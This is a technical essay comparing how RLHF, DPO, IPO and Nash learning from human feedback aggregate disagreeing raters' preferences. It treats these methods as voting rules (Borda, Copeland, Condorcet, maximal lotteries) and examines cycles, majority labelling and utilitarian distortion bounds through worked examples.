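RLHF's second stage scores new responses from the policy, while offline DPO, the usual kind, uses only the responses in its dataset. Swamy and colleagues stress that these scores add no information about the raters, because the reward model that produces them was trained on the same comparisons. But the scores do apply what the reward model learned from those comparisons to responses the policy is likely to produce.

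Suppose the model can also write a fourth answer, D, which no rater has seen. DPO's loss depends only on the ratios among the probabilities of A, B and C, so it can reach its minimum whether D's probability is 1 percent or 90 percent. D's probability changes as a side effect of how the network adjusts to the other three. The votes don't determine D's score in RLHF either, but the reward model assigns it one, and reinforcement learning then raises or lowers D's probability based on that score. The outcome depends on how well each method's scores generalize to unfamiliar text.

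Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit scores with those of a separate reward model, using a model with two billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries. In another, they kept the prompts the same and changed which model wrote the responses. DPO's implicit scores picked the preferred response less reliably than the separate reward model in both experiments.

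Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of scorer from the same six language models on the same data and found more mixed results. The separate reward models held up better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit scores did as well or better. Their analysis of training suggests a likely cause of the implicit scores' weakness on paraphrases. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole text, which tends to be similar for two texts with the same meaning. An implicit score adds up the log-ratios of particular tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

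The same paper casts doubt on one simple version of the idea that judging is easier than writing. In this version, implicit scores are poor because DPO has to learn to write good answers in order to judge them. If that were right, the scores should fail on problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Razin and colleagues tested this with the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point once. The implicit scorer told valid trips from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the separate reward model, yet the same model could not write a single valid trip. This result does not rule out Swamy and colleagues' argument about the amount of data each search needs.

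Much of this evidence comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model supplied the judgments, so disagreement among human raters can't have caused the gap. The gap may still affect how such disagreement is settled. Where each prompt has only one rater, opposing votes offset each other only to the extent that the model generalises across prompts. A scorer that relies more on exact wording would pool fewer of these votes, so the two routes could balance the same raters' preferences differently. This seems the most plausible way for ordinary DPO and RLHF to settle disagreement differently, but tests that measure accuracy against a single label cannot detect it.

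Collecting new comparisons during training has a clearer effect. At β = 1, the policy that either route produces from the five raters' votes gives C a probability of only 11 percent. If the developers sample new pairs from this policy, A is compared with B between three and five times as often as either is compared with C. If the same five raters judge these pairs and the developers fit new scores to the new votes alone, A now leads B by about 0.19, because B's earlier lead came from beating C, which now appears less often.

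If the old reward model judges the new pairs instead, B stays ahead, because the judgements then follow a single set of scores and the choice of pairs no longer matters. So online DPO with human judges can favour A where ordinary RLHF favours B. This difference depends on disagreement among raters, since a single rater whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model would give the same order in every round. It also depends on whether developers ask the raters again or reuse their old answers, and they can do either with both methods. RLHF would also switch to A if its developers refitted the reward model to the new human votes.

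### Pairs with a single label

When a prompt has one pair of responses and one label, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite scores, for the same reason as when every rater puts C last. The loss keeps falling as the score gap between the two responses grows, and adding more labels that all agree doesn't change this.

In DPO, that growth happens inside the policy. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 4.6, which corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 under the Bradley-Terry model, requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of about 10²⁰. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fisch and colleagues which found that DPO's implicit scores drift towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. This can happen because the loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities,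 so both can fall while responses outside the dataset gain probability.

A separate reward model trained on the same labels uses the same loss, which again has no minimum. If the reward model memorised every pair and reinforcement learning then reached its exact optimum, RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO. In practice, the reward model scores new responses in the second stage, so an extreme score it has memorised for one old response has little direct effect. The result depends mainly on the pattern it learned across many pairs. DPO has no second stage, so the memorised gaps remain in the policy.

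Disagreement among the raters affects the result here, even though the dataset doesn't show it. Suppose developers show the pair A and B to one of the five raters, chosen at random. The label has a 60 percent chance of favouring A and a 40 percent chance of favouring B, and a model that memorises the label becomes certain either way. Voting theorists call this rule, in which one randomly chosen voter decides the outcome, random dictatorship. Over many similar prompts, the model would give short answers on about 60 percent of them and detailed answers on the rest, depending on who judged each one. A model that pooled the votes would instead learn a mild preference for short answers on all of them.

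More labels per pair would help, since a single dissenting vote makes the best gap for that pair finite. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes the problem worse, because it removes the dissent. IPO's fixed margin avoids the problem without new data.

### A reference policy that favours the wrong response

Yang and colleagues make the most direct attack on the equivalence. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the response it beat. For every pair in the data, this requires

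log π_ref(winner) − log π_ref(loser) > −(r(winner) − r(loser)) / β

The condition fails when the reference policy gives the losing response a much higher probability and the difference in scores is too small to offset this. According to the paper, RLHF then reaches a compromise with the reference policy, while DPO keeps raising the probability of the winning response.

The earlier two-response case, with three votes for A, two for B and a reference policy that gives A 10 percent, provides a test. RLHF at β = 1 raised A only to 14 percent, so the condition fails. DPO looks for the policy at which

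σ( log(π(A) / π(B)) − log(0.1 / 0.9) ) = 0.6

The solution is π(A) / π(B) = 1/6, which again gives A a probability of 14 percent. The two routes must give the same result even though the condition fails, because the identity linking scores to log-ratios holds whichever response comes out ahead. Yang and colleagues accept this in their appendix, writing that the substitution "holds regardless of the sign", but they still maintain that the objectives differ.

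The proof of that claim depends on the labels containing no dissent. It starts from the optimal RLHF policy and relies on DPO's loss falling when the winner is made slightly more likely. The loss does fall if the dataset records only votes for the winner, but here it also contains two votes for B. Raising the score gap by 0.2 from its optimum of 0.41 lowers the loss on the three votes for A but raises the loss on the two votes for B by more, so the total rises from 3.365 to 3.389. With the dissenting votes included, RLHF's policy is also DPO's optimum.

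Another problem with the argument is that it would also work when the condition holds, because the step in which the loss falls does not use the condition's failure. It would then show that the routes differ in that case too, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. The proof establishes only the divergence caused by one-sided labels, which occurs with any reference policy.

The condition fails more often when raters are closely split. With the same reference policy and β = 1, a 95 to 5 majority would put A ahead of B, but a 60 to 40 majority does not. But this affects both routes equally. On contested questions, a model trained by either route can still mostly produce the answer that was more likely before training.

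Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5 percent of the pairs in a standard dataset, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. This figure is less surprising given that the log-probabilities of whole responses differ by tens of units, partly because longer texts are less probable, while the average correction from the scores was only 0.20. Whether the condition held for a pair therefore depended mostly on which response already had the higher probability under the reference policy, and that was close to an even chance.

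Their experiments do suggest that a bad starting point harms DPO. They spoiled the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from 20 to 40 percent of the data, then ran DPO and their own variant, which adds an extra margin in favour of each winner. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, DPO won 15 to 17 percent of comparisons after a correction for length, and the variant won 24 to 28 percent. The extra margin is useful when the reference policy is poor and the labels are right, but on a pair where raters are split, it would favour whichever side the label recorded. The experiments did not include RLHF, so they don't show whether it would have done better with the spoiled reference policy.

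## The case for letting majorities decide

For the five raters, RLHF and DPO both raise B the most, although three of the five rank A first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this result is wrong, using the same pattern of votes with three colours as the options. They hold that the model should produce any response that a majority ranks first and, more generally, any Condorcet winner.

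Supporters of majority rule point out that if the model produces B, three of the five raters would rather have A, and no majority prefers any other response to A. They also point out that B leads only because the raters were shown C, which none of them ranks first. Developers choose which responses raters see, so by including C they can accidentally settle the dispute between A and B.

Halpern and colleagues note that some critics have also long complained that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this to models that feel like "the safe average", which it attributes partly to the training loss and not only to safety tuning. The theory gives no estimate of how large the effect is.

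Letting majorities decide means accepting that they will sometimes pick the more divisive answer. Here the majority picks A, which two raters place last.

Developers who do want this can replace the training objective with one that needs no scores, or keep the usual loss and change the labels.

### A lottery that no other lottery beats

A rule that follows majorities must specify what to do when no Condorcet winner exists. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, which Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Fishburn developed in 1984. Like a language model, this rule returns a probability distribution over responses.

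The calculation starts from the margin matrix. Its entry M(y, z) is the number of raters who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. For the five raters it is:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | −5 | 0 |

Now suppose two players each name a response at the same moment, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the other's. The second player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. Players may randomise. If one draws from distribution p and the other from q, the first player receives on average

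sum over y and z of: p(y) · M(y, z) · q(z)

A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which this average is never negative for any q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one exists, and a linear program can find one.

In the five-rater example, a player who always names A never loses, because A's row has no negative entry. A player who names B or C with probability p loses by p on average to one who always names A. The only maximal lottery therefore puts all its probability on A.

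When majority preferences form a cycle, every fixed choice loses to some other response, so randomising is necessary. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Against an opponent who always picks A, a lottery wins with probability p(C) and loses with probability p(B), so p(C) must be at least p(B) if the lottery is not to lose more often than it wins. Against opponents who always pick B or C, the same reasoning requires p(A) to be at least p(C) and p(B) to be at least p(A). All three probabilities must therefore be one third.

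When the margins in a cycle of three responses differ, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven, so A gets 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. B gets the largest share because the only response that beats it, A, loses heavily to C. C gets the smallest share even though it is the Borda winner.

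Reversing one vote on each pair left every win total unchanged, so RLHF and DPO treated the two electorates identically. The maximal lottery distinguishes them because B beats both rivals after the reversal and therefore receives all of the probability.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt. It shows that, under certain assumptions about how individuals compare lotteries, maximal lotteries come from the only method that treats raters equally and meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. The adapted independence condition ensures that the collective comparison of A with B never depends on C, but the lottery chosen from all three responses can still depend on C. Removing C from the 23 ballots raises A's probability from 27 percent to 100 percent, because A beats B by 12 to 11. Removing a response that has zero probability in the lottery,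 such as C in the five-rater example, does not change the lottery.

### How common cycles should be

The treatment of cycles matters more when there are many responses, because any group of three can form a cycle. If three raters rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6 percent. With more raters, the figure levels off near 9 percent. A language model can give far more than three responses to a prompt, and 100 responses contain 161,700 groups of three.

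*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that even with three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues say this happens as the number of raters grows, but that cannot hold for a small, fixed set of responses, because with three responses the probability approaches only 9 percent as raters are added.

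Random rankings probably make cycles look more common than they are. If an odd number of raters differ only in their ideal answer length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal, their majority preferences cannot form a cycle. This follows from a result the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Length was the most frequent cause of disagreement in the samples that Zhang, Wang and colleagues read, although raters care about other things too. A cycle among poor responses also does no harm if one good response beats them all.

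Still, a single Condorcet winner among all possible texts is unlikely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that majority rule can apply to groups of responses. The Smith set is the smallest group in which every member beats every response outside it by majority, and one always exists. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries that raters rank differently. This works if the group is small, but when majority preferences contain many cycles, the Smith set can include most of the responses, so belonging to it guarantees little.

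### How NLHF trains towards the lottery

A margin matrix covering every possible response would be too large to write out, so NLHF approximates the game with neural networks. Munos and colleagues begin with the preference model, which estimates the win rate of one response against another. Developers can prompt a language model to choose between two answers, then train it further on human comparisons. The trained model can represent all three of the five raters' win rates, which Bradley-Terry scores could not match. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned win rates do not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, whereas a reward model's scores do when raters disagree.

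In the next step, two policies play a game in which each responds to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its response. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. A win rate is a rescaled margin, so this game is equivalent to the margin game, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is the maximal lottery. The proof also covers indifferent raters, provided they choose at random rather than, for example, picking whichever answer comes first.

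As in RLHF, developers add a KL penalty. Each policy pays β times its own distance from the reference policy. (Munos and colleagues write τ for this weight.) They prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y) / β) / Z

where w(y) is the average win rate of y against responses from π itself, with a response counting as half a win against an identical one. This is the RLHF formula with w(y) in place of the reward. A Borda score is also an average win rate, but against a fixed set of rivals. In NLHF the rivals change as the policy changes. Once the policy has nearly stopped producing C, beating C is worth almost nothing, and B loses its advantage.

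With a uniform reference policy, the five raters' votes give these equilibria:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| β = 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| β close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

So NLHF does not always favour the Condorcet winner. B leads until β falls to about 0.43, the point at which C's share drops to 20 percent. With a stronger penalty, the policy stays close enough to the reference that C remains a common opponent, and NLHF favours the Borda winner just as RLHF does. The proof that NLHF matches the maximal lottery applies only without the penalty. (The same β does not mean the same strength in the two methods, since win rates lie between 0 and 1 and reward scores have no limits.)

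To train a language model, developers sample one response from the current policy and another from an opponent. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins. The reward for reinforcement learning is that estimate minus one half and minus a KL term.

If the policy always plays against its current self, training can keep returning to the same policies. In the three-way cycle, a policy that mostly produces A learns to produce C, then B, then A again. The average of all past policies may converge even when the latest policy does not, but storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference policy. For a policy stored as a simple table of probabilities, they prove that after T steps the latest version is within a KL distance of 8 / (β²(T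 + 1)) of the equilibrium. This guarantee weakens as β shrinks and the equilibrium approaches majority rule.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced self-play preference optimisation (SPO), one of several related methods that use self-play more directly. One policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. The paper presents the equilibrium as a way to handle ties under Copeland's rule. It also likens ordinary reward models and DPO to Copeland's rule, but the comparison holds only when the labels are majority verdicts.

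IPO follows Borda on a fixed dataset in which all pairs are equally common. But Munos and colleagues cite work by Calandriello and colleagues showing that an online version, which learns from new pairs generated by the current policy, approximates the NLHF equilibrium. So for IPO, the source of the rival responses affects the voting rule more than whether there is a reward model.

### Experiments with colours and summaries

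Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two rules on Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters, using RLHF with PPO for one copy and SPO for another.

When the simulated raters followed the five-rater pattern, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the Borda winner, and SPO gave almost all of it to the majority's first choice. When the researchers removed the colour that nobody ranked first, RLHF switched to the majority's choice and SPO stayed with it. When the raters' preferences formed a three-way cycle, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one colour, apparently at random, and produced it every time.

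These results match the theory, but the setup made the task easier for SPO. SPO took the win rates directly from the dataset, while RLHF had to train a reward model. A tenth of each SPO training batch was also an even sample of the three colours. Neither method had a KL penalty, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of β in the equilibria above. The experiment is best read as a check that the two algorithms carry out the rules attributed to them in the proofs.

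Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge pairs of summaries. The judge chose their best Nash-MD model over an RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time. Plain self-play beat RLHF 48.9 percent of the time, and a model trained only against the fixed reference policy did so 14.8 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that these results do not show NLHF is superior, since the preference model and reward model may have differed in quality and they did little tuning. The AI judge also gives only one verdict per pair, so the test measures the quality of the summaries, not how each method handles disagreement among raters.

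### Giving the ordinary loss majority labels

Xiao and colleagues want to keep reward models and propose collecting several votes on each pair, then training only on the majority verdict. The earlier argument about win totals implies that both RLHF and DPO then follow Copeland's rule. For the five raters, A comes first with two majority wins, followed by B with one and C with none.

If each rater has a consistent ranking of all the responses, this method also respects unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers B to C. Then B wins a majority against every response that C does, and B also beats C, so B's total is higher.

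The scores are less informative than before. With a small penalty to keep them finite, A leads B by as much as B leads C, even though raters preferred A to B by three votes to two and B to C by five to none. In a three-way cycle, every response wins one contest, so all scores are equal and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives A a probability of 90 percent, the trained policy will too, whereas the maximal lottery for a cycle with equal margins would give A a probability of one third.

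A reward model with a restricted form may also be unable to represent the Copeland order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) offers an alternative for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. Its rule, leximax Copeland, looks at the responses that such a model can rank first and gives first place to the one with the most majority wins. It then fills each later place in the same way. One version also ranks one response above another whenever every rater prefers it. Developers can apply this version knowing only which response wins each majority contest and where raters are unanimous. The paper presents the rule as a theoretical result, not as an attempt to outperform existing RLHF methods.

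### Whether one label per pair is enough

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it violates majority rule. They answer that most datasets contain only one label for each pair of responses. A single label is automatically the majority verdict on its pair, so standard RLHF already follows Copeland's rule. They prove that when every pair has exactly one label, the fitted scores rank a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. They call this success "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of hiring more raters.

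The theorem is correct, but its Condorcet winner is the winner according to the recorded labels. Each label comes from one rater, and a different rater might have given the opposite answer. For the five-rater example, the chances are:

| How raters are assigned | A wins both its contests | B wins both its contests | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater judges all three pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
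| A new random rater judges each pair | 36% | 40% | 24% |

If one rater labels every pair for a prompt, the result is the random dictatorship described earlier. If a new rater labels each pair, B is more likely than A to be the Condorcet winner in the labels, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the five raters. The theorem does not ensure that the majority's choice wins in either case.

These figures assume that the model learns each prompt separately. If it generalises, it combines labels from many similar prompts. In Dong and colleagues' mathematical description, a model that cannot distinguish two pairs of responses fits the average of their win rates. Suppose thousands of prompts each have a short, a thorough and a clumsy answer, with one label per pair. About 60 percent of the labels comparing short and thorough answers will favour the short one. The model then fits the original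 win rates, and its scores follow Borda again. One label per pair therefore gives a random result if the model memorises and the Borda result if it generalises. It reliably gives the majority result only when raters mostly agree.

Majority votes among a few raters have a similar problem. Suppose developers draw raters at random from a large population split like the five, and the model combines labels across prompts. A comes first only if more than two thirds of the labels favour it over each rival. With one rater per pair, 60 percent of the labels favour A, so B wins. With three, the majority verdict favours A 64.8 percent of the time, and B still wins. With five, this rises to 68.3 percent, and A comes first. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more raters and much more data. If the population were split 51 to 49, developers would need nearly 7,000 raters per pair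 to identify the majority 95 percent of the time.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

Developers could also leave individual votes in the data and change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry loss follows the majority when there is only one pair to fit, but departs from majority rule when one set of scores has to cover several pairs. The paper presents replacement losses that imitate other voting rules and still work with ordinary gradient-based training.

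One imitates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, each comparison adds

σ(−d / τ)

where τ is a small positive number. This term is near 0 when the scores agree with the rater and near 1 when they disagree, however large the gap. The total is therefore roughly the number of contradicted comparisons. The five raters supply 15 comparisons. The ranking A, B, C contradicts four of them, B, A, C contradicts five and B, C, A contradicts six, so A comes first. Unlike majority labelling, this approach can work with one label per pair, provided the model combines labels from similar prompts, since 60 percent support is enough to decide which order contradicts fewer labels.

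The other loss is meant to imitate Copeland's rule. Each comparison adds

−tanh( k · (σ(d / τ) − 1/2) ) + (λ/2) · d²

where k controls how sharply the curve levels off and λ keeps the scores finite. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the best scores favour the majority's choice. For three or more responses the link to Copeland is weaker. Their limit theorem counts a response's wins according to the model's own scores and not according to the raters.

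Large and small values of λ suggest different rules. If λ is large, score gaps stay small and the tanh curve is almost straight, so the expression has the same form as IPO's squared loss, which follows Borda. If λ is small and the curve is steep, the loss roughly counts contradicted comparisons, as the Kemeny loss does. For the five raters, B would come first with a large λ and A with a small one.

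Both losses are also harder to minimise than Bradley-Terry's. They are nearly flat where the scores strongly contradict a comparison, so training may fail to correct an early mistake. An and colleagues make claims only about the best possible scores, not about whether training will reach them.

### Narrow majorities, margins and cost

Even if these methods work as intended, 51 percent of raters can decide every outcome. With two responses and no KL penalty, for example, the maximal lottery always selects the response they prefer. Somebody has to lose an election for a single office, but a language model answers many prompts. If the same majority prefers short answers each time, the raters who prefer detail lose on every prompt.

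Xiao and colleagues raise this objection themselves. When three raters prefer one response and two prefer the other, they suggest the model should produce the responses 60 and 40 percent of the time. Their most demanding standard extends this idea to larger sets of responses by dividing raters into groups with compatible preferences and giving each group a share of the probability proportional to its size. For the five raters, the model would produce A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C never, the same as under a random dictatorship. Neither standard RLHF nor majority labelling meets this standard in general.

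Supporters of majority rule can reply that Borda-based training has the same problem. With only two responses, RLHF also favours the 51 percent, and with a weak enough KL penalty it almost always produces their choice. Under either method, a stronger penalty leaves more probability on the minority's choice. In NLHF at β = 0.1, if raters split 60 to 40 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy produces the majority's choice 73 percent of the time. But the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which may have little to do with what the minority wants. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make this criticism of RLHF, and it also applies to NLHF. They liken a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more text have more influence.

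Another objection is that majority rule ignores useful information. Copeland's rule discards the size of every majority. Maximal lotteries use margins, but only when no Condorcet winner exists, so B's unanimous win over C has no effect on A's victory. The usual reply is that a margin measures how many people prefer one response, not how much they prefer it, and that raters' agreement about C is not evidence about whether A is better than B. This reply is persuasive if C is a bad answer that developers happened to include, but less so if margins are indirect evidence of how much each response benefits people. Gölz and colleagues found that NLHF also does well when judged by that benefit, at least in the worst case.

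A more practical concern is the computation a preference model requires. It needs 28 evaluations to compare every pair among eight responses, while a reward model can score them in eight. A preference model also has more to learn, because ten responses have 45 separate win rates but only nine independent score gaps. Munos and colleagues expect preference models to save some work over time. When a policy changes and developers collect new comparisons, they can add the data to an existing preference model but may have to refit a reward model from scratch. Majority labelling does not need a preference model but requires several raters for each pair. The Kemeny loss needs neither, but it is harder to optimise.

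## The case for maximising average benefit to raters

Borda scores and majority votes count how many raters prefer a response without measuring how much it matters to them. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two responses. Every rater values the first at 0.5. Nine in ten value the second at 1, but the tenth finds it offensive and values it at −10, so its average value is −0.1. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the second response still wins 56 percent of comparisons, and RLHF, DPO and NLHF would all make it more likely.

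Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for many people should instead maximise average utility, the mean value that raters place on a response. On this view, a voting rule is only as good as the responses it selects. Gölz and colleagues make a weaker claim, that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

This target avoids some of the trouble that voting rules run into. Whether A has a higher average than B doesn't depend on C. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only methods that work from rankings. But average utility depends on information that rankings leave out. Here are two sets of values that fit the five raters' rankings equally well:

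| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: three raters who like brevity | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First set: two raters who like detail | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **First set: average** | **0.36** | **0.70** | **0.20** |
| Second set: three raters who like brevity | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second set: two raters who like detail | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Second set: average** | **0.64** | **0.18** | **0.08** |

A method that uses only the rankings must treat both sets alike. RLHF and DPO favour B, which is right for the first set but loses 72 percent of the achievable average in the second. NLHF with a weak penalty loses about half of the achievable average in the first set because it favours A, the right choice only for the second.

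### Why an average

Shirali and colleagues argue against other targets, such as the utility of whoever benefits least, which might appeal to someone who cares about every rater. They reason that a rater's choices depend only on the gaps between his or her values, as with Bradley-Terry scores, so choices can reveal only those gaps. A sensible target should therefore rank responses the same way if a constant is added to all of one rater's values.

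The worst-off rule fails this test. Suppose one rater values X at 1 and Y at 2, while another values X at 4 and Y at 2. The lowest value is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule picks Y. Adding 5 to both of the first rater's values raises the lowest value for X to 4 and leaves it at 2 for Y, so the rule now picks X. The addition doesn't change which option either rater would choose, and X's average is 0.5 higher than Y's both before and after.

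Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the raters' values, plus a constant, pass the test. The result has three conditions:

- A response's total depends only on how raters value that response.
- There are enough possible responses for raters' values to fall anywhere within some interval.
- The total responds to those values in a regular way, for example continuously.

The test determines only the order of responses, and any increasing function of a weighted sum gives the same order. With a KL penalty, the choice of function matters because the size of the gaps between scores affects the policy. The first condition also excludes Borda from the theorem, since a response's Borda score depends on the other responses it is compared with, so the case against Borda needs a separate argument.

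The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Shirali and colleagues take equal weights as the natural choice, but they call the weighting a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Adding up different people's values is also difficult because it requires a common scale, which in this model comes from how consistently each rater chooses. If two raters have the same tastes but one chooses more consistently, the model by definition assigns that rater larger differences in value between options, so that rater counts for more.

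Halpern and colleagues describe an egalitarian objection. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, captures this preference. It also fails the test above, so a developer using it would have to set a zero point for each rater, which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

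### What anonymous comparisons reveal

The two sets of values look identical only if every rater is certain. Real raters hesitate, and they presumably hesitate more when little is at stake. Gölz and colleagues build this into their model. Each rater values responses between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability

σ( η · (u(y) − u(z)) )

where u is that rater's own utility and η is rater sharpness. (They write β for it.) At η = 5, a rater choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 0.7 percent of the time.

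At η = 5, with the first set of values, the three raters who like brevity value A only 0.1 above B, so they pick it 62 percent of the time, while the other two pick B 99 percent of the time. A's win rate against B drops from 60 to 38 percent. B now beats both rivals, and RLHF, DPO and NLHF all favour it. With the second set, A beats B 70 percent of the time and all three methods favour A. In both cases, the favoured response is the best one.

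As η rises and raters' choices become sharper, those choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences. In the first set, A regains its majority over B once η passes about 16, and NLHF with a weak penalty switches back to A. In the second set, B regains the highest Borda score at about η = 19, and RLHF and DPO switch back to B.

If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, its win rate would equal one half plus a constant times the difference in average utility, and the response with the highest average would win a majority against every other response. The logistic curve is nearly linear around zero but flattens at larger gaps, where a preference ten times as strong has much less than ten times the effect.

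Because of that flattening, different populations can produce the same data. At η = 5, suppose one rater in five values X at 1 and Y at 0, while the others value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. The minority picks X 99 percent of the time and the majority picks Y 62 percent of the time, so the win rate is almost exactly even (a minority of 19.9 percent makes it exact). X's average utility is 0.20 and Y's is 0.08. If the labels X and Y are swapped, the comparisons look the same, but Y now has 2.5 times the average utility of X. A developer could not tell which population had produced the comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them, if the raters were anonymous.

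An even split between two responses can come from raters who are all indifferent or from a population divided equally between strong opposing preferences. The model's choice of response makes no difference if the raters are indifferent, but if they are divided, either response leaves half of them badly served. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases.

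Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for any continuous choice model with at least two responses and two types of rater. In one proof, they take any population, multiply all its values by 100, and add indifferent raters until the original ones make up 1 percent. The average is unchanged, but 99 in every 100 comparisons are now coin flips. With larger multipliers, the data approach pure noise, so no number of comparisons fixed in advance is enough. This proof requires values that can grow without limit, but the example with X and Y does not. Both depend on raters being anonymous, and linking several comparisons to one rater can recover some of the missing information.

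### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues also give an example in which DPO favours the worst of three summaries. Three equally common types of rater value them as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

When raters compare medium with short, the first and third types pick medium 73 percent of the time and the second type picks it 5 percent of the time. Medium wins 50.3 percent of these comparisons overall and, by symmetry, the same share against long. Short and long tie with each other, so the Borda score is about 0.503 for medium and 0.498 for the other two. DPO and RLHF therefore raise medium the most.

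Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity, but the medium summary's margin is very small. A developer would need more than 90,000 comparisons to distinguish its 50.3 percent win rate from an even one with reasonable confidence. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO produces the medium summary 36 percent of the time and each of the others 32 percent. A policy trained on the true averages would produce the medium summary less than 2 percent of the time. DPO's slight preference for the medium summary is a smaller failing than its weak response to a real difference in average utility. If the raters' choices were half as sensitive to differences in utility, the medium summary would win only 47.6 percent of its comparisons and DPO would get the order right.

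Medium beats each rival by a bare majority, so it is the Condorcet winner, and NLHF without a penalty would always produce it. The complaint that Borda favours bland answers therefore applies to majority rule too in this case.

### How much a method can lose

Since no method can always find the response with the highest average utility, the remaining question is how far short it can fall. Voting theorists measure this with distortion, which for a given method is

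the largest possible value of: best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

where the maximum runs over all populations of raters. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of what was possible.

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 for voters who submit exact rankings. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no deterministic rule has bounded distortion without assumptions about utilities, and with many voters the best randomised rule picks a winner uniformly at random. Distortion can be unbounded because one voter's stake in the result could outweigh everyone else's without the rankings showing it.

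Gölz and colleagues found much better bounds for raters who choose probabilistically. With utilities between 0 and 1, unlimited comparisons and no KL limit, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses and each rater makes one comparison. This is about η/2 for sharp raters, and 2.53 at η = 5. NLHF achieves it exactly. RLHF and DPO, which then always produce the Borda winner, do worse. Gölz and colleagues placed their distortion between roughly η and the square of the formula above, which grows like η²/4.

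Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since closed most of that gap. They show that Borda's distortion is at most twice the unavoidable minimum, so for sharp raters it is close to η. For η below about 3.8, the older bound is still tighter.

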